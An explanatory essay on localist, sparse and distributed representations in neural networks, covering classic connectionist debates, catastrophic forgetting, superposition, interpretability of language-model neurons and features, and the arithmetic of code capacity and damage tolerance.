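# Localist and distributed representations, and what they mean for overseeing AI

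## What is the difference between a localist, a sparse and a distributed representation?

Localist and distributed representations are two ways a network of simple computing elements can stand for things such as words, faces and ideas. In a localist representation each thing has its own element, while in a distributed representation each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements, and the same elements are used for many things. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since the 1970s over which scheme brains use. The question has come up again in research on large language models, where engineers want to know whether a single element has a meaning that a person can understand.

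### Units, activations and weights

Each element of the network, called a unit, holds one number at a time, its activation, which measures how strongly it is responding. Units affect one another through weighted connections. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, and a negative weight inhibits it. To compute a unit's next activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. Activations change from moment to moment with the input, while weights change slowly through learning and store the network's long-term knowledge.

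Most later writers start from the definitions in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed one, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder observed in 1991 that some writers call a code distributed if it merely uses many units for each item. A localist code with fifty identical copies of every unit would pass that test, and most localist theories do assume such copies. The code is still localist because no unit helps to represent more than one item.

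In a sparse code, only a small share of the units is active for any one entity. This definition doesn't specify what each unit stands for, so a sparse code may be localist or distributed. People often use "localized" more loosely, as a matter of degree, for any code near the localist end, with few units per concept and few concepts per unit.

### Localist for what?

A small model of reading illustrates these definitions. McClelland and Rumelhart built it to explain why people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than on its own (*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, 1981). The model has three levels of units. The bottom level detects the strokes in printed letters, the middle level has one unit for each letter in each of four positions (104 in total), and the top level has one unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words.

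Suppose the model is shown WORK and the four matching letter units become fully active, at 1. Each adds 0.07 to the input of every word unit that has that letter in that place, and subtracts 0.04 from the input of every other word unit. The unit for *work* receives 4 × 0.07 = 0.28. The unit for *word*, which shares three letters, receives 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17, and *weak*, which shares two, receives 0.06. The input is negative for words such as *wear*, which share only one letter. Word units also inhibit one another, so the best match suppresses the others. Active word units send excitation back to their letters, which is how the model explains why letters are easier to recognize in words. In a run where the visible strokes of the last letter fitted both K and R, the activation of the unit for *word* rose at first, then fell below its resting level as the unit for *work* became more active.

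Psychologists usually call this a localist model because it has a unit for every word. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, called for a more careful description. The word level is localist relative to words, and the letter level is localist relative to letters in positions. But each word activates four letter units, each of which takes part in many other words, so the letter level is distributed relative to words. It is also sparse, with four of its 104 units active. The two descriptions of the letter level differ only in which entities the units are supposed to represent. Plaut and McClelland were arguing against a defender of localist codes, and McClelland contributed to both the model and the 1986 chapter, but their point follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on taking their side.

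How a unit is classified usually depends on which entities one chooses. Even the unit for *time* stands for a whole class of things, every printed instance of the word. The same difficulty arises with language models, where researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives the example of a unit that responds to closely related idioms in two languages, and one could count those idioms as one concept or two.

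### Two dimensions that people run together

The table shows four concepts, each coded in three ways over eight units. Each digit is one unit, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Concept | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1000 0000 | 1000 0010 | 1110 0010 |
| dog | 0100 0000 | 1001 0000 | 1001 1010 |
| car | 0010 0000 | 0001 0100 | 0101 0101 |
| bus | 0001 0000 | 0000 0110 | 0010 1101 |

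In the localist column, the last four units can represent four other concepts. In the sparse distributed column, two of the eight units are active for each concept, and the units that are inactive in all four rows would be used in the patterns for other concepts. A quarter is a large share for a sparse code, but a table with realistic proportions would not fit on a page. In the dense column, half the units are active for each concept. Cat and dog share two active units while cat and car share one, so the overlap reflects similarity. The localist column has no overlap, so cat is as far from dog as it is from bus.

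In the sparse distributed column, the first unit responds to cat and dog, which one could sum up as "pet". The fourth responds to dog and car, which no obvious word covers. The code is equally sparse for both units, but only the first is easy to name. Plaut and McClelland distinguish sparsity, the fraction of units that something activates, from perplexity, the degree to which the things one unit responds to are unrelated. Their perplexity has nothing to do with the language-model score of the same name. A unit with high perplexity is "multiplex", roughly what AI researchers now call polysemantic.

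They drew the distinction because the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers had sorted distributed codes into three kinds. Dense codes have many active units that each respond to unrelated things, coarse codes have many active units that each respond to similar things, and sparse codes have few active units that each respond to unrelated things. This scheme links the number of active units to whether each unit responds to similar things, but the two can vary separately. Cells in a rodent's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire when the animal is in a particular place. Their activity is very sparse, but one cell can fire in completely different places in two enclosures that closely resemble each other. This makes the cell multiplex and shows that units in a sparse code don't necessarily have readable meanings.

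The sparse distributed column also shows a problem with sharing units. Cat and car together activate units 1, 4, 6 and 7. Dog and bus together activate the same four, so the two scenes cannot be told apart from the activity. This ambiguity, which arises when several distributed patterns are active at once in the same units, is called the superposition catastrophe. The idea is older than, and different from, the superposition that language model researchers discuss, which means storing more features than there are units.

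### Where the activity is and where the knowledge is

Watching the units is often not enough to tell a localist code from a distributed one. Even in a localist code, one input can activate several units and one unit can respond to several inputs. For example, WORK partly activates the unit for *word*. Hinton and colleagues had already conceded that a localist network in which activation spreads to similar concepts is hard to distinguish from a distributed one. The difference they found was that the localist network has a particular unit that acts as a "handle" for the concept, to which a name or any other arbitrary fact can attach.

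Plaut and McClelland attribute much of the confusion to using one name for two questions. One concerns activity, or how many units respond to an entity and what else those units respond to. The other concerns knowledge, or whether the weights that let the network recognize the entity converge on one unit or are spread across the connections of many. In the reading model, the two questions have different answers. The word TIME activates four letter units, which is a distributed pattern, but the knowledge that these letters spell a word is stored only in the connections of the single unit for *time*. If that unit is deleted, the model no longer has the word, though the four letter units still respond as before. Hinton and colleagues also built a network in which each middle unit served a whole set of words. When they removed one of those units, several words typically became slightly less reliable,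 but no word disappeared.

Ablation, which means switching a unit off in this way or fixing it at its average activation, directly tests where knowledge lies. Recording activity alone measures selectivity, meaning how narrow a set of inputs the unit responds to, and only for the inputs the experimenter tried. Plaut and McClelland cite a study of 850 neurons in the temporal lobes of monkeys in which one cell responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to a second. That cell may be devoted to the first face, but it may equally respond to some detail that none of the other 26 had, or to a hundred faces outside the set.

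The neuroscience terms "grandmother cell" and "concept cell" differ in whether they involve a claim about knowledge or only about activity. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person or thing and is needed to recognize it. Concept cells are neurons that researchers have recorded in human patients. They respond to one person, place or thing across pictures and names, and sometimes to associated things. These recordings show when a cell is active, but not what the patient would lose without it.

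### The parts of a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the parts compactly. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream:

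residual stream after block *i* = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The neurons of a language model are the hidden units in its MLPs. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, using its incoming weights and a nonlinear function. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so what it adds always lies along the same line and varies only in size and sign.

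A neuron thus has an input side and an output side, and one may be easier to interpret than the other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) opens with the example of a neuron that fires when a text mentions the fourth Gospel's author, and also when it mentions John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but it contributes "John" in both cases.

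MLP neurons are a better place to look for meaning than arbitrary numbers inside the model because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from mixtures of them. Arora and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate coordinates, so in theory a single coordinate should mean no more than a random mixture of coordinates. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, starts from the finding that the coordinates do stand out in real models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

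Many researchers nevertheless gave up on neurons as the thing to read. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, pointed to one neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and to one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. If a layer has 512 neurons, its state at any moment is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and Bricken and colleagues write that state **x** as approximately

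**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature and each *f* is how active that feature is. The older vocabulary carries over directly. If **d**₁ runs along the axis of a single neuron, the layer has a localist code for feature 1. If it cuts across many axes, and those neurons also serve other features, the code is distributed. And if the list of directions is longer than the list of neurons, they cannot all be at right angles and must overlap slightly, which is superposition.

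To find the directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They tried lists of between 512 and 131,072 features for the 512 neurons they studied. Whether they work with neurons or features, researchers often then trace a circuit, the set of units and connections that carries out one behavior, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the parents". Arora and colleagues test a proposed circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average activation and checking whether the behavior remains.

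In discussions of circuits, "sparse" can also describe the connections between units. Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on a given input, while weight sparsity means that most connections are zero. The reading model has activation sparsity but not weight sparsity, because a word activates only four letter units, but every letter unit has an excitatory or inhibitory connection to every word unit.

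These differences affect oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check and correct what a model is doing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that nobody can reliably predict harmful behavior or rule it out without understanding a model's internal mechanisms. Arora and colleagues hope that circuits will expose reasoning steps that a model does not put into words. How hard this is depends on how the model represents concepts. An overseer could monitor a single neuron if it stood for "this request is a test", but if that concept is a direction across thousands of neurons, someone has to find the direction first, usually by training another network that describes the model only approximately. A neuron that reliably signals dangerous expertise is useful for detecting it, but deleting the neuron removes the expertise only if the expertise depends on it.

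## Why did connectionists disagree about which code minds use?

Connectionists explain perception, memory and language with networks of simple units that learn by changing their weights. From the 1980s their dominant school was the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, which assumed that minds store their knowledge of words, faces and objects in distributed form. A small group, including the psychologists Mike Page and Jeffrey Bowers, replied that minds also need units that each stand for one familiar thing. Both camps knew that sharing units has benefits and drawbacks, but they disagreed about how serious the drawbacks are and whether a theorist may simply decide which code a model uses.

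### What sharing units gains and what it costs

The main argument for distributed codes is generalization, the ability to respond sensibly to something new. For example, in the earlier table's dense distributed code for cat, dog, car and bus, each concept activates four of the eight units. Cat shares two of its units with dog, one with car and one with bus. Suppose all eight units feed a single output, which should be 1 for things with fur, and every weight starts at zero.

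Suppose this network is trained on cat alone. Its output for cat is 0 and should be 1, so learning divides the correction equally among cat's four active units, and each of their weights rises to 0.25. Dog now produces 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 without any training, while car and bus produce 0.25 each. Some of what the network learned about cats has carried over to dogs, and less of it to vehicles. In a localist code, cat's own unit would get a weight of 1, and the other three concepts would still produce 0.

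If the same output instead means "purrs", training on cat gives the same weights and dog again produces 0.5, but the right answer for dog is now 0. Correcting the error takes 0.125 off each of dog's four weights. Dog then produces 0, but two of those weights also belong to cat, whose output drops from 1 to 0.75. The network has partly unlearned cats by learning about dogs. Alternating training between the two would undo the loss, because the weights would gradually come to rely on the units that only one of the animals uses. A localist network would not have had this problem.

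In larger networks the damage can be far worse. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment that drew attention to it. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set had fallen from 100 percent to 20 percent. After five more rounds it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People forget more gradually. When volunteers in an older experiment learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, their memory for the first pairs faded slowly. The sudden loss in networks became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic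 forgetting.

Later work suggested that the problem varied. Some networks that failed every test on the old material could relearn it very quickly, so their weights must have kept something of it, but other networks showed no sign of this. McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared if they first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain. New items from such a domain resemble the old ones and mostly require similar weights.

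French's remedy was to reduce the overlap. At each training step, his method slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered the rest, so that each pattern came to use only a few units. This protected old knowledge as long as there were not too many patterns, but in structured domains, networks with such sparse codes generalized worse and were less able to tell items apart. The cat and dog example would lead us to expect this, because new learning disrupts old knowledge through the same shared weights that let the network generalize.

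McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this trade-off by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new events quickly in sparse, separate codes. The cortex learns slowly, from old and new experience mixed together, and builds distributed codes that generalize. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, but showed no benefit from their earlier training when the delay went back to 40. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly. A simple PDP network would behave in almost the same way, so brains may also be prone to this kind of forgetting.

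### The localist manifesto

Page (2000) argued for the localist side in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto*. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, restates the earlier paper's definition, under which a model is localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. That unit may respond more weakly to similar words, and it may have copies, so the model can lose one unit without losing the word. The layers below it may be distributed to any degree. Page was arguing against "thoroughgoing" distributed models, which have no such units at any level for the entities they are supposed to explain.

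The manifesto also offered a general model of how a network could learn such units. *Combining distributed and localist computations in real-time neural networks* (Carpenter, 1999) explains how the model avoids interference. The network has a reserve of uncommitted units. If an input is close enough to a pattern a unit has already stored, nothing changes. If it differs by more than a set threshold, an uncommitted unit stores the new pattern. Because old weights never change, new learning cannot damage old learning.

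Carpenter, who was sympathetic to the project, pointed out that each unit stores a single example and never improves on it, so a unit that stored the first dog it was shown would learn nothing from the next hundred that matched it. A fuller model could let committed units go on learning in a controlled way. Carpenter also noted that Page's definition allows the lower layers of a localist model to be distributed, so those layers can suffer from the interference that the top layer avoids. Carpenter was working on networks that changed the learning rule so that distributed codes could learn quickly without catastrophic forgetting, which suggests that the problem is partly due to how standard networks learn and not to shared units as such.

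Other commentators found the proposal too loose or too narrow. Berkeley (2000), in *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of "localist"*, argued that the definition used vague terms and let in awkward cases. *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000) welcomed the approach but objected that the model had no way to represent events, situations, actions or plans. Page replied in *Sticking to the manifesto* (2000) that none of the commentators had questioned whether localist modelling was viable. He maintained that localist models can store averages of many examples as well as single ones, that interference does not affect them, and that their learning rules are biologically plausible.

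Under this definition, a localist network still relies on distributed patterns to generalize. Critics had long charged that localist networks were look-up tables, which can return only what someone has put into them. In Page's kind of model, a new input partly activates the units for everything similar to it, so the network can generalize. But Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, observed that which units it activates depends on the distributed patterns that arrive from the level below. They complained that Page never explained how a network would arrive at good patterns at that lower level. Backpropagation, the standard training method, finds such patterns by itself, adjusting each weight according to its share in the final error.

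### Choosing a code or letting the network find one

This complaint was part of a broader disagreement about method. Plaut and McClelland thought a modeller should start from general principles of processing and learning, train a network on the task, and look at the representations that result, rather than stipulate the code. If the network behaves as people do, its code helps explain why a brain might be organized that way. Otherwise, the principles need to change.

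Plaut and McClelland illustrated the problem with the age-of-acquisition effect, in which people are quicker with words they learned early in life. Page had shown how a localist system with three added assumptions would produce this effect. Plaut and McClelland replied that the system would produce no effect without those assumptions, so localist theory could have accommodated either result. They had heard from colleagues that networks trained by backpropagation show the effect without added assumptions. Similarly, they argued that if localist learning is fast and does not interfere with old knowledge, there is no reason for the cortex to learn slowly, and localist theory does not explain why the brain divides learning between the cortex and hippocampus. In 2017, Page still thought the reasoning behind this two-systems hypothesis was faulty.

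In 1986 Hinton trained a network on the relationships within two families that had the same structure, without specifying which code it should use. The input did not indicate which people were similar. On some runs, single hidden units came to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family. More often, Plaut and McClelland report, these properties appeared as principal components of the activity, which are directions that involve many units. The network learned the same facts either way, but a person could read these properties from individual units only on some runs.

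Plaut and McClelland theorized that the kind of code a network learns depends on its task. In a systematic task, similar inputs call for similar outputs. Reading English aloud is mostly systematic, since words with similar spellings tend to sound alike. Overlapping codes for similar inputs help in such tasks, and training tends to produce dense codes. In an unsystematic task, similar inputs can call for quite different outputs, as when two people who look alike have unrelated names. Overlap then causes errors, and training tends to produce sparser codes that overlap less. Plaut and McClelland considered localist codes useful in unsystematic tasks, though they expected sparse distributed codes to handle large numbers of items better. They also admitted that the pattern was "not particularly well documented".

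Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, tested part of this by training networks on up to 1,000 random pairings of input and output patterns. They varied the number of pairs, the number of hidden units and the share of active input units, and repeated each of the 36 combinations ten times. They counted a hidden unit as localist if its activation for one input differed from its activation for every other input by more than half of the possible range. No unit in any of the networks met this standard, and none did when they sorted random patterns into 50 groups and gave each group a single output. Localist units appeared only when the inputs were photographs of faces and several pictures of each person led to the same output. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017)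 shows 16 such units among 500 hidden units.

So an arbitrary task is not enough to produce localist units, and Vankov and Bowers said they did not yet understand what would be. Their result is less of a problem for Plaut and McClelland than it may seem, because they tested only for units devoted to one input. The code could have become much sparser, as the theory predicts, without any unit passing that test.

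### Holding several things in mind

The localists' other main argument concerns short-term memory. Distributed patterns that are active together form an ambiguous blend, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. In the sparse distributed code from the same table, for example, cat and car together activate the same four units as dog and bus. This looks like a serious obstacle for any mind that has to remember a list. A localist code avoids it because each item has its own unit.

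Botvinick and Plaut built a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into themselves and so carry activity forward in time. It recalled lists of letters about as well as people do. They explained that it had learned which sequences were likely and, when a blend was ambiguous, settled on the most likely sequence that fitted it. Bowers objected that people can also repeat made-up words such as "blip, blap", and that a bias towards familiar sequences would pull the answer towards real words.

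In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. It developed localist units for letters and for whole words, including one that responded only to *cot*, and the more words it had to hold, the more such units it developed. In a more informative follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), they asked whether such a network could also deal with new words.

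Each network had 30 input units, 200 hidden units and 30 output units, plus one more input unit and one more output unit to mark the end of a list. Every word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. Some networks learned 30 words and others 300. Some trained on one word at a time, while others trained on lists of up to nine words until they could recall half of the lists of six familiar words.

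| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Strongly selective letter units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | None |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The network in the third row failed because it had to hold several words at once. Its small vocabulary alone doesn't explain the failure, since the network that learned the same 30 words singly handled most new words. Bowers and colleagues argue that with 30 words, the network could still resolve blends by favouring familiar words, which ruined its performance on new ones. With 300, too many combinations fitted each blend for this to work, so the network developed units for single letters, which worked for both new and familiar words.

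The researchers measured selectivity by comparing a unit's weakest response to any word containing a letter with its strongest response to any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and off for all others. Fourteen units scored above 0.5, each for a different letter, and five repetitions of the experiment averaged about 12 such units. Again, selective units appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary. Difficulty alone did not produce them, since a network with only ten hidden units needed ten million trials to master single words and developed none.

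These results are solid, but people often describe them too broadly. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, sums them up as distributed codes for single items and localist codes for sequences, which leaves out the size of the vocabulary. The units in the follow-up were localist relative to letters, but the code was still distributed relative to words, since each word consists of three letters and each letter occurs in many words. The experimenters had also built the letters into the network by giving each one its own unit at the input and the output.

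Bowers and colleagues also deleted the selective units one by one and tested the network on single words. Deleting any one of the 29 units that switched on for a particular letter, including those with scores as low as 0.1, caused failure on an average of 25 percent of the words that contained the letter and on almost none of the others. That is a large effect for one unit in 200. But deleting the more selective units did less damage. Averaged from the figures in the paper, the loss was about 16 percent for the 14 most selective units and 33 percent for the 15 weaker ones. Deleting the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for the letter *i*, had no effect, perhaps because a second *i* unit covered for it. Deleting that second unit, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an *i*. The letter *x* had only one selective unit, yet deleting it changed nothing, so the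 network must have stored *x* in some other, presumably distributed, form as well.

All these recordings and deletions used one word at a time. They show that the letter units appeared when the network had to remember lists, but not how the network used them to remember which letter belonged to which word.

Bowers and colleagues also allow that a network can recall lists with distributed codes if it never holds two patterns in the same units at the same moment. Some models store the list in the connection weights and activate the items one after another. A network could also alternate quickly between patterns. The superposition catastrophe is therefore an objection only to holding several distributed patterns in the same units at once, and it remains open whether brains do that. In *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, Garagnani (2024) raises a similar worry,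 arguing that standard feed-forward networks cannot keep several concepts active and distinct. A transformer partly avoids this problem because it has a separate vector for each token, though many features may still be active together within one vector.

The simulations gave Bowers a reply on method. Plaut and McClelland had asked theorists to see which codes learning discovers, and networks of the type they used had learned localist ones. Bowers added that dozens of studies of deep networks had found highly selective units, some of them in networks trained on one item at a time. By Plaut and McClelland's own principle, then, localist codes must have computational advantages under some conditions. That seems right, and the PDP approach allows for it. Plaut and McClelland had written in 2000 that the structure of the problem determines whether a code will be "localist-like or more distributed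 in character".

### What counts as one thing?

Plaut and McClelland returned to the subject in 2010 with a more basic objection, replying to an article by Bowers that defended grandmother cells as biologically plausible. They argued that anyone who says a unit stands for one thing must be able to say what counts as one thing. That seems easy for a grandmother, but they asked readers to imagine the piece of toast Bowers had for breakfast on 28 February 2009. Bowers recognized it as toast without having seen it before, so he can't have relied on a unit for that particular slice.

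A localist could say that the unit stands for toast in general, or could have a separate unit for each kind of toast, depending on the bread, the toasting and what is on top. However finely the kinds are divided, some slices that differ in ways that occasionally matter will still activate the same unit. If the localist instead gave every slice its own unit, a new slice would be recognizable only through the combined activity of many old units, which Plaut and McClelland would call distributed knowledge. They preferred overlapping patterns, in which the shared part captures what slices have in common and the rest captures how they differ.

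Bowers answered the same year, and quotes his answer in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a blog post prompted by a 2017 study of face cells in monkeys. He said the theory concerns familiar things that people can identify. Someone who cannot tell one tulip in a vase from the next needs only a unit for tulips. The vivid impression of a particular tulip could come from the whole set of units active at the lower levels of the visual system.

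This answers the claim that localists need a unit for every slice of toast, and it isn't circular, because experimenters can test separately whether someone can tell two tulips apart. It also suggests a prediction, that a gardener who learns to recognize individual tulips should acquire new units for them. But it doesn't answer the rest of the objection. A person may have no name or memory for either of two slices and still see that one has more butter, and on Bowers's account that difference lies in a pattern over many lower-level units. In effect, both sides now describe a layered system with a lot of distributed coding in it. They still disagree about whether, at some level, the knowledge needed to identify a familiar thing comes together in dedicated units.

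Even defenders of such units disagree about what they would stand for. Bowers says they code "familiar categories" and gives one's grandmother as an example. The psychologist Max Coltheart, also a localist modeller, objected in a comment under the post that a grandmother is an individual, not a category, and that a cell responding to any category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell.

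Anyone who builds a localist network faces the practical problem of deciding when an input is different enough to need a new unit. In models like Page's, this depends on a threshold. Plaut and McClelland asked whether a reader who meets the misspelling "ANTARTICA" should acquire a separate unit for it. In their experience, a modeller had to tune such thresholds very carefully, often to suit the particular training set. The builder of a distributed network doesn't have to make this decision in advance, but anyone who wants to describe in words what the network has learned still has to decide where one concept ends and the next begins.

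### Clarity as an argument

Most of these arguments concern what a code does for the mind that uses it. In a commentary on the manifesto, *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), Cook argued instead that being able to understand localist networks matters more than the computational advantages Page listed. Cook thought that distributed representations normally can't be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology, whereas the meaning of the processing in a localist network can be transparent.

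Plaut and McClelland saw no obvious adaptive advantage in units that correspond to meaningful entities, and they did not think the convenience of such units to modellers was a reason to expect them in brains. In 2010 they added that a good model should reproduce the brain's pattern of similarities between things, and that being able to interpret its individual units mattered less. Their argument about evolution is hard to fault, since brains did not evolve to be easy to interpret.

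When people build a network and want to check it, however, readability is a benefit in itself, and engineers can choose to accept its drawbacks. But a readable unit is not always a useful guide to how the network works. In the word-list simulations, the unit with the score of 0.99 looked like the detector for *i*, yet the network recalled single words just as well without it.

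## How many concepts can each code hold, and how well does it survive noise and damage?

PDP theorists claimed that distributed codes can represent more things than localist codes with the same number of units, and that they degrade less when units fail. Both claims are partly arithmetic, so a small example can show how far they hold. The example used here is a layer of 100 units, each either on or off.

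### A hundred units, ten of them dead

If each concept has its own unit, the layer can represent 100 concepts. If any pattern of on and off units can stand for a concept, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A sparse code in which exactly five units are on for each concept falls in between:

C(100, 5) = (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 patterns

Destroying ten of the 100 units at random removes ten concepts from the one-unit code and leaves the other 90 intact. In the five-unit code, a pattern stays whole if none of its five units is destroyed, which has a probability of C(90, 5) / C(100, 5), or about 0.58. It is lost completely only if all five are destroyed, which has a probability of 252 / 75,287,520, or about 3 in a million. Most damaged patterns lose just one unit. The numbers are similar for noisy units. If each unit has a 10 percent chance of failing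 to respond on any one occasion, a five-unit pattern appears whole with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Connectionists call this gradual loss graceful degradation, and it occurred in the network from which Hinton and colleagues removed single units. Vankov and Bowers note that this network had 20 hidden units for 20 words, so a localist layer of the same size could have given each word its own unit, but removing any unit would then have lost a whole word. But trained networks don't always degrade gracefully, as the deletions in the word-list simulations showed.

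A localist code can get the same protection by using several copies of each unit, which Page's definition allows. With five copies, the chance of losing a concept completely is again about 3 in a million, but the 100 units can then hold only 20 concepts.

The five-unit code also holds fewer concepts if it has to survive damage. If all 75 million patterns represent concepts, a pattern that loses one unit can no longer be identified, because its four remaining units belong to 96 different patterns. To survive that loss, the patterns in use must differ by more than one unit, so most of the 75 million must go unused.

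Suppose no two patterns share more than one unit. Any two surviving units from a pattern are then enough to identify it, so the layer loses a concept only if at least four of that concept's five units fail. At most 480 patterns can meet the limit on sharing. Each pattern that contains a given unit also uses four of the other 99, and no other pattern containing that unit can reuse those four. A unit can therefore belong to at most 24 patterns, and 100 × 24 / 5 = 480.

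A simple construction gives 361 patterns. It uses 95 of the units, in five rows of 19, with rows and positions both numbered from 0. Each choice of whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 18 gives a pattern with one active unit in every row, at position *a* × (row number) + *b*, wrapping around to 0 after 18. Any two of these patterns share at most one unit. Adding a third term, *c* × (row number)², with *c* also from 0 to 18, gives 6,859 patterns, any two of which share at most two units.

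| Code for 100 units | Concepts | Chance that a given concept is no longer identifiable after ten units die |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of each unit | 20 | 0.0003% |
| One unit each | 100 | 10% |
| Five-unit patterns sharing at most one unit | 361 | 0.03% |
| Five-unit patterns sharing at most two units | 6,859 | 0.7% |
| Every five-unit pattern | 75,287,520 | 42% |
| Every pattern | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100% |

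Sharing units is still better than copying them, because it gives 18 times as many concepts as five copies do and the risk of loss remains very small. But a code that has to survive damage holds hundreds or thousands of concepts rather than millions. These figures also assume that something downstream can match a damaged pattern to the right concept.

### What a pattern count leaves out

A count of patterns also leaves out how many things the layer has to represent at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a maximally dense code makes most sense if items never occur together. If they do, their patterns form ambiguous blends, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe.

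The network is also limited in how many unrelated facts it can learn about its concepts. An output unit that reads the layer has 100 weights, one for each unit, so it can produce freely chosen values for at most 100 patterns. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a single threshold unit, whose output is either yes or no, can typically learn random answers for about two patterns per weight, or 200 patterns here. A localist code allows 100 arbitrary facts, one for each unit. The dense code's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 10²⁸ to a factor of about two when unrelated facts are attached to concepts through a single output.

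Neuroscientists have used a version of the pattern count as evidence about brains. Page discusses a 1996 study by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. The number of faces they could distinguish from the neurons' activity grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They estimated that *N* neurons could represent about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50 percent accuracy, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

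Page tested this reasoning by repeating the monkey study's measurements on a network that was localist by construction, with one unit for each of 110 pictures of faces. The measurements always left out the unit devoted to the face on display. The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially, at a rate between 2^(0.24*N*) and 2^(0.42*N*). By the original study's logic, 100 such units could represent between 150 million and 10¹³ faces, but the network needed 110 units for 110 faces. The growth was exponential because each unit responded partly to faces that resembled its own, so the remaining units carried information about a face even without its own unit. The network also scored 0.85 on a sparseness index where scores above about 0.60 supposedly indicate a very distributed code.

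This is a convincing objection to the inference, though it doesn't show that the monkeys' neurons were localist. It also shows that extrapolating an exponential curve from 14 cells is risky.

### Sparse coding as a middle course

In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent the world as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The idea is appealing partly because neurons use energy to fire.

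In the 100-unit layer, a localist code picks out one of 100 concepts with a single active unit, which conveys log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of information. A five-unit pattern conveys 26.2 bits, or 5.2 bits per active unit. A dense pattern conveys 100 bits with about 50 units active, or only 2 bits per active unit. Judged only by information per active unit, the localist code is the most efficient.

But cells also need energy when they are silent. Suppose that each unit's upkeep takes a hundredth of the energy needed to keep it active. Upkeep for all 100 units then adds the energy of one active unit to every code. The localist code now gives 3.3 bits per unit of energy, the five-unit code 4.4 and the dense code 2.0. The figure of one hundredth is only illustrative, and the best number of active units rises as upkeep takes more energy.

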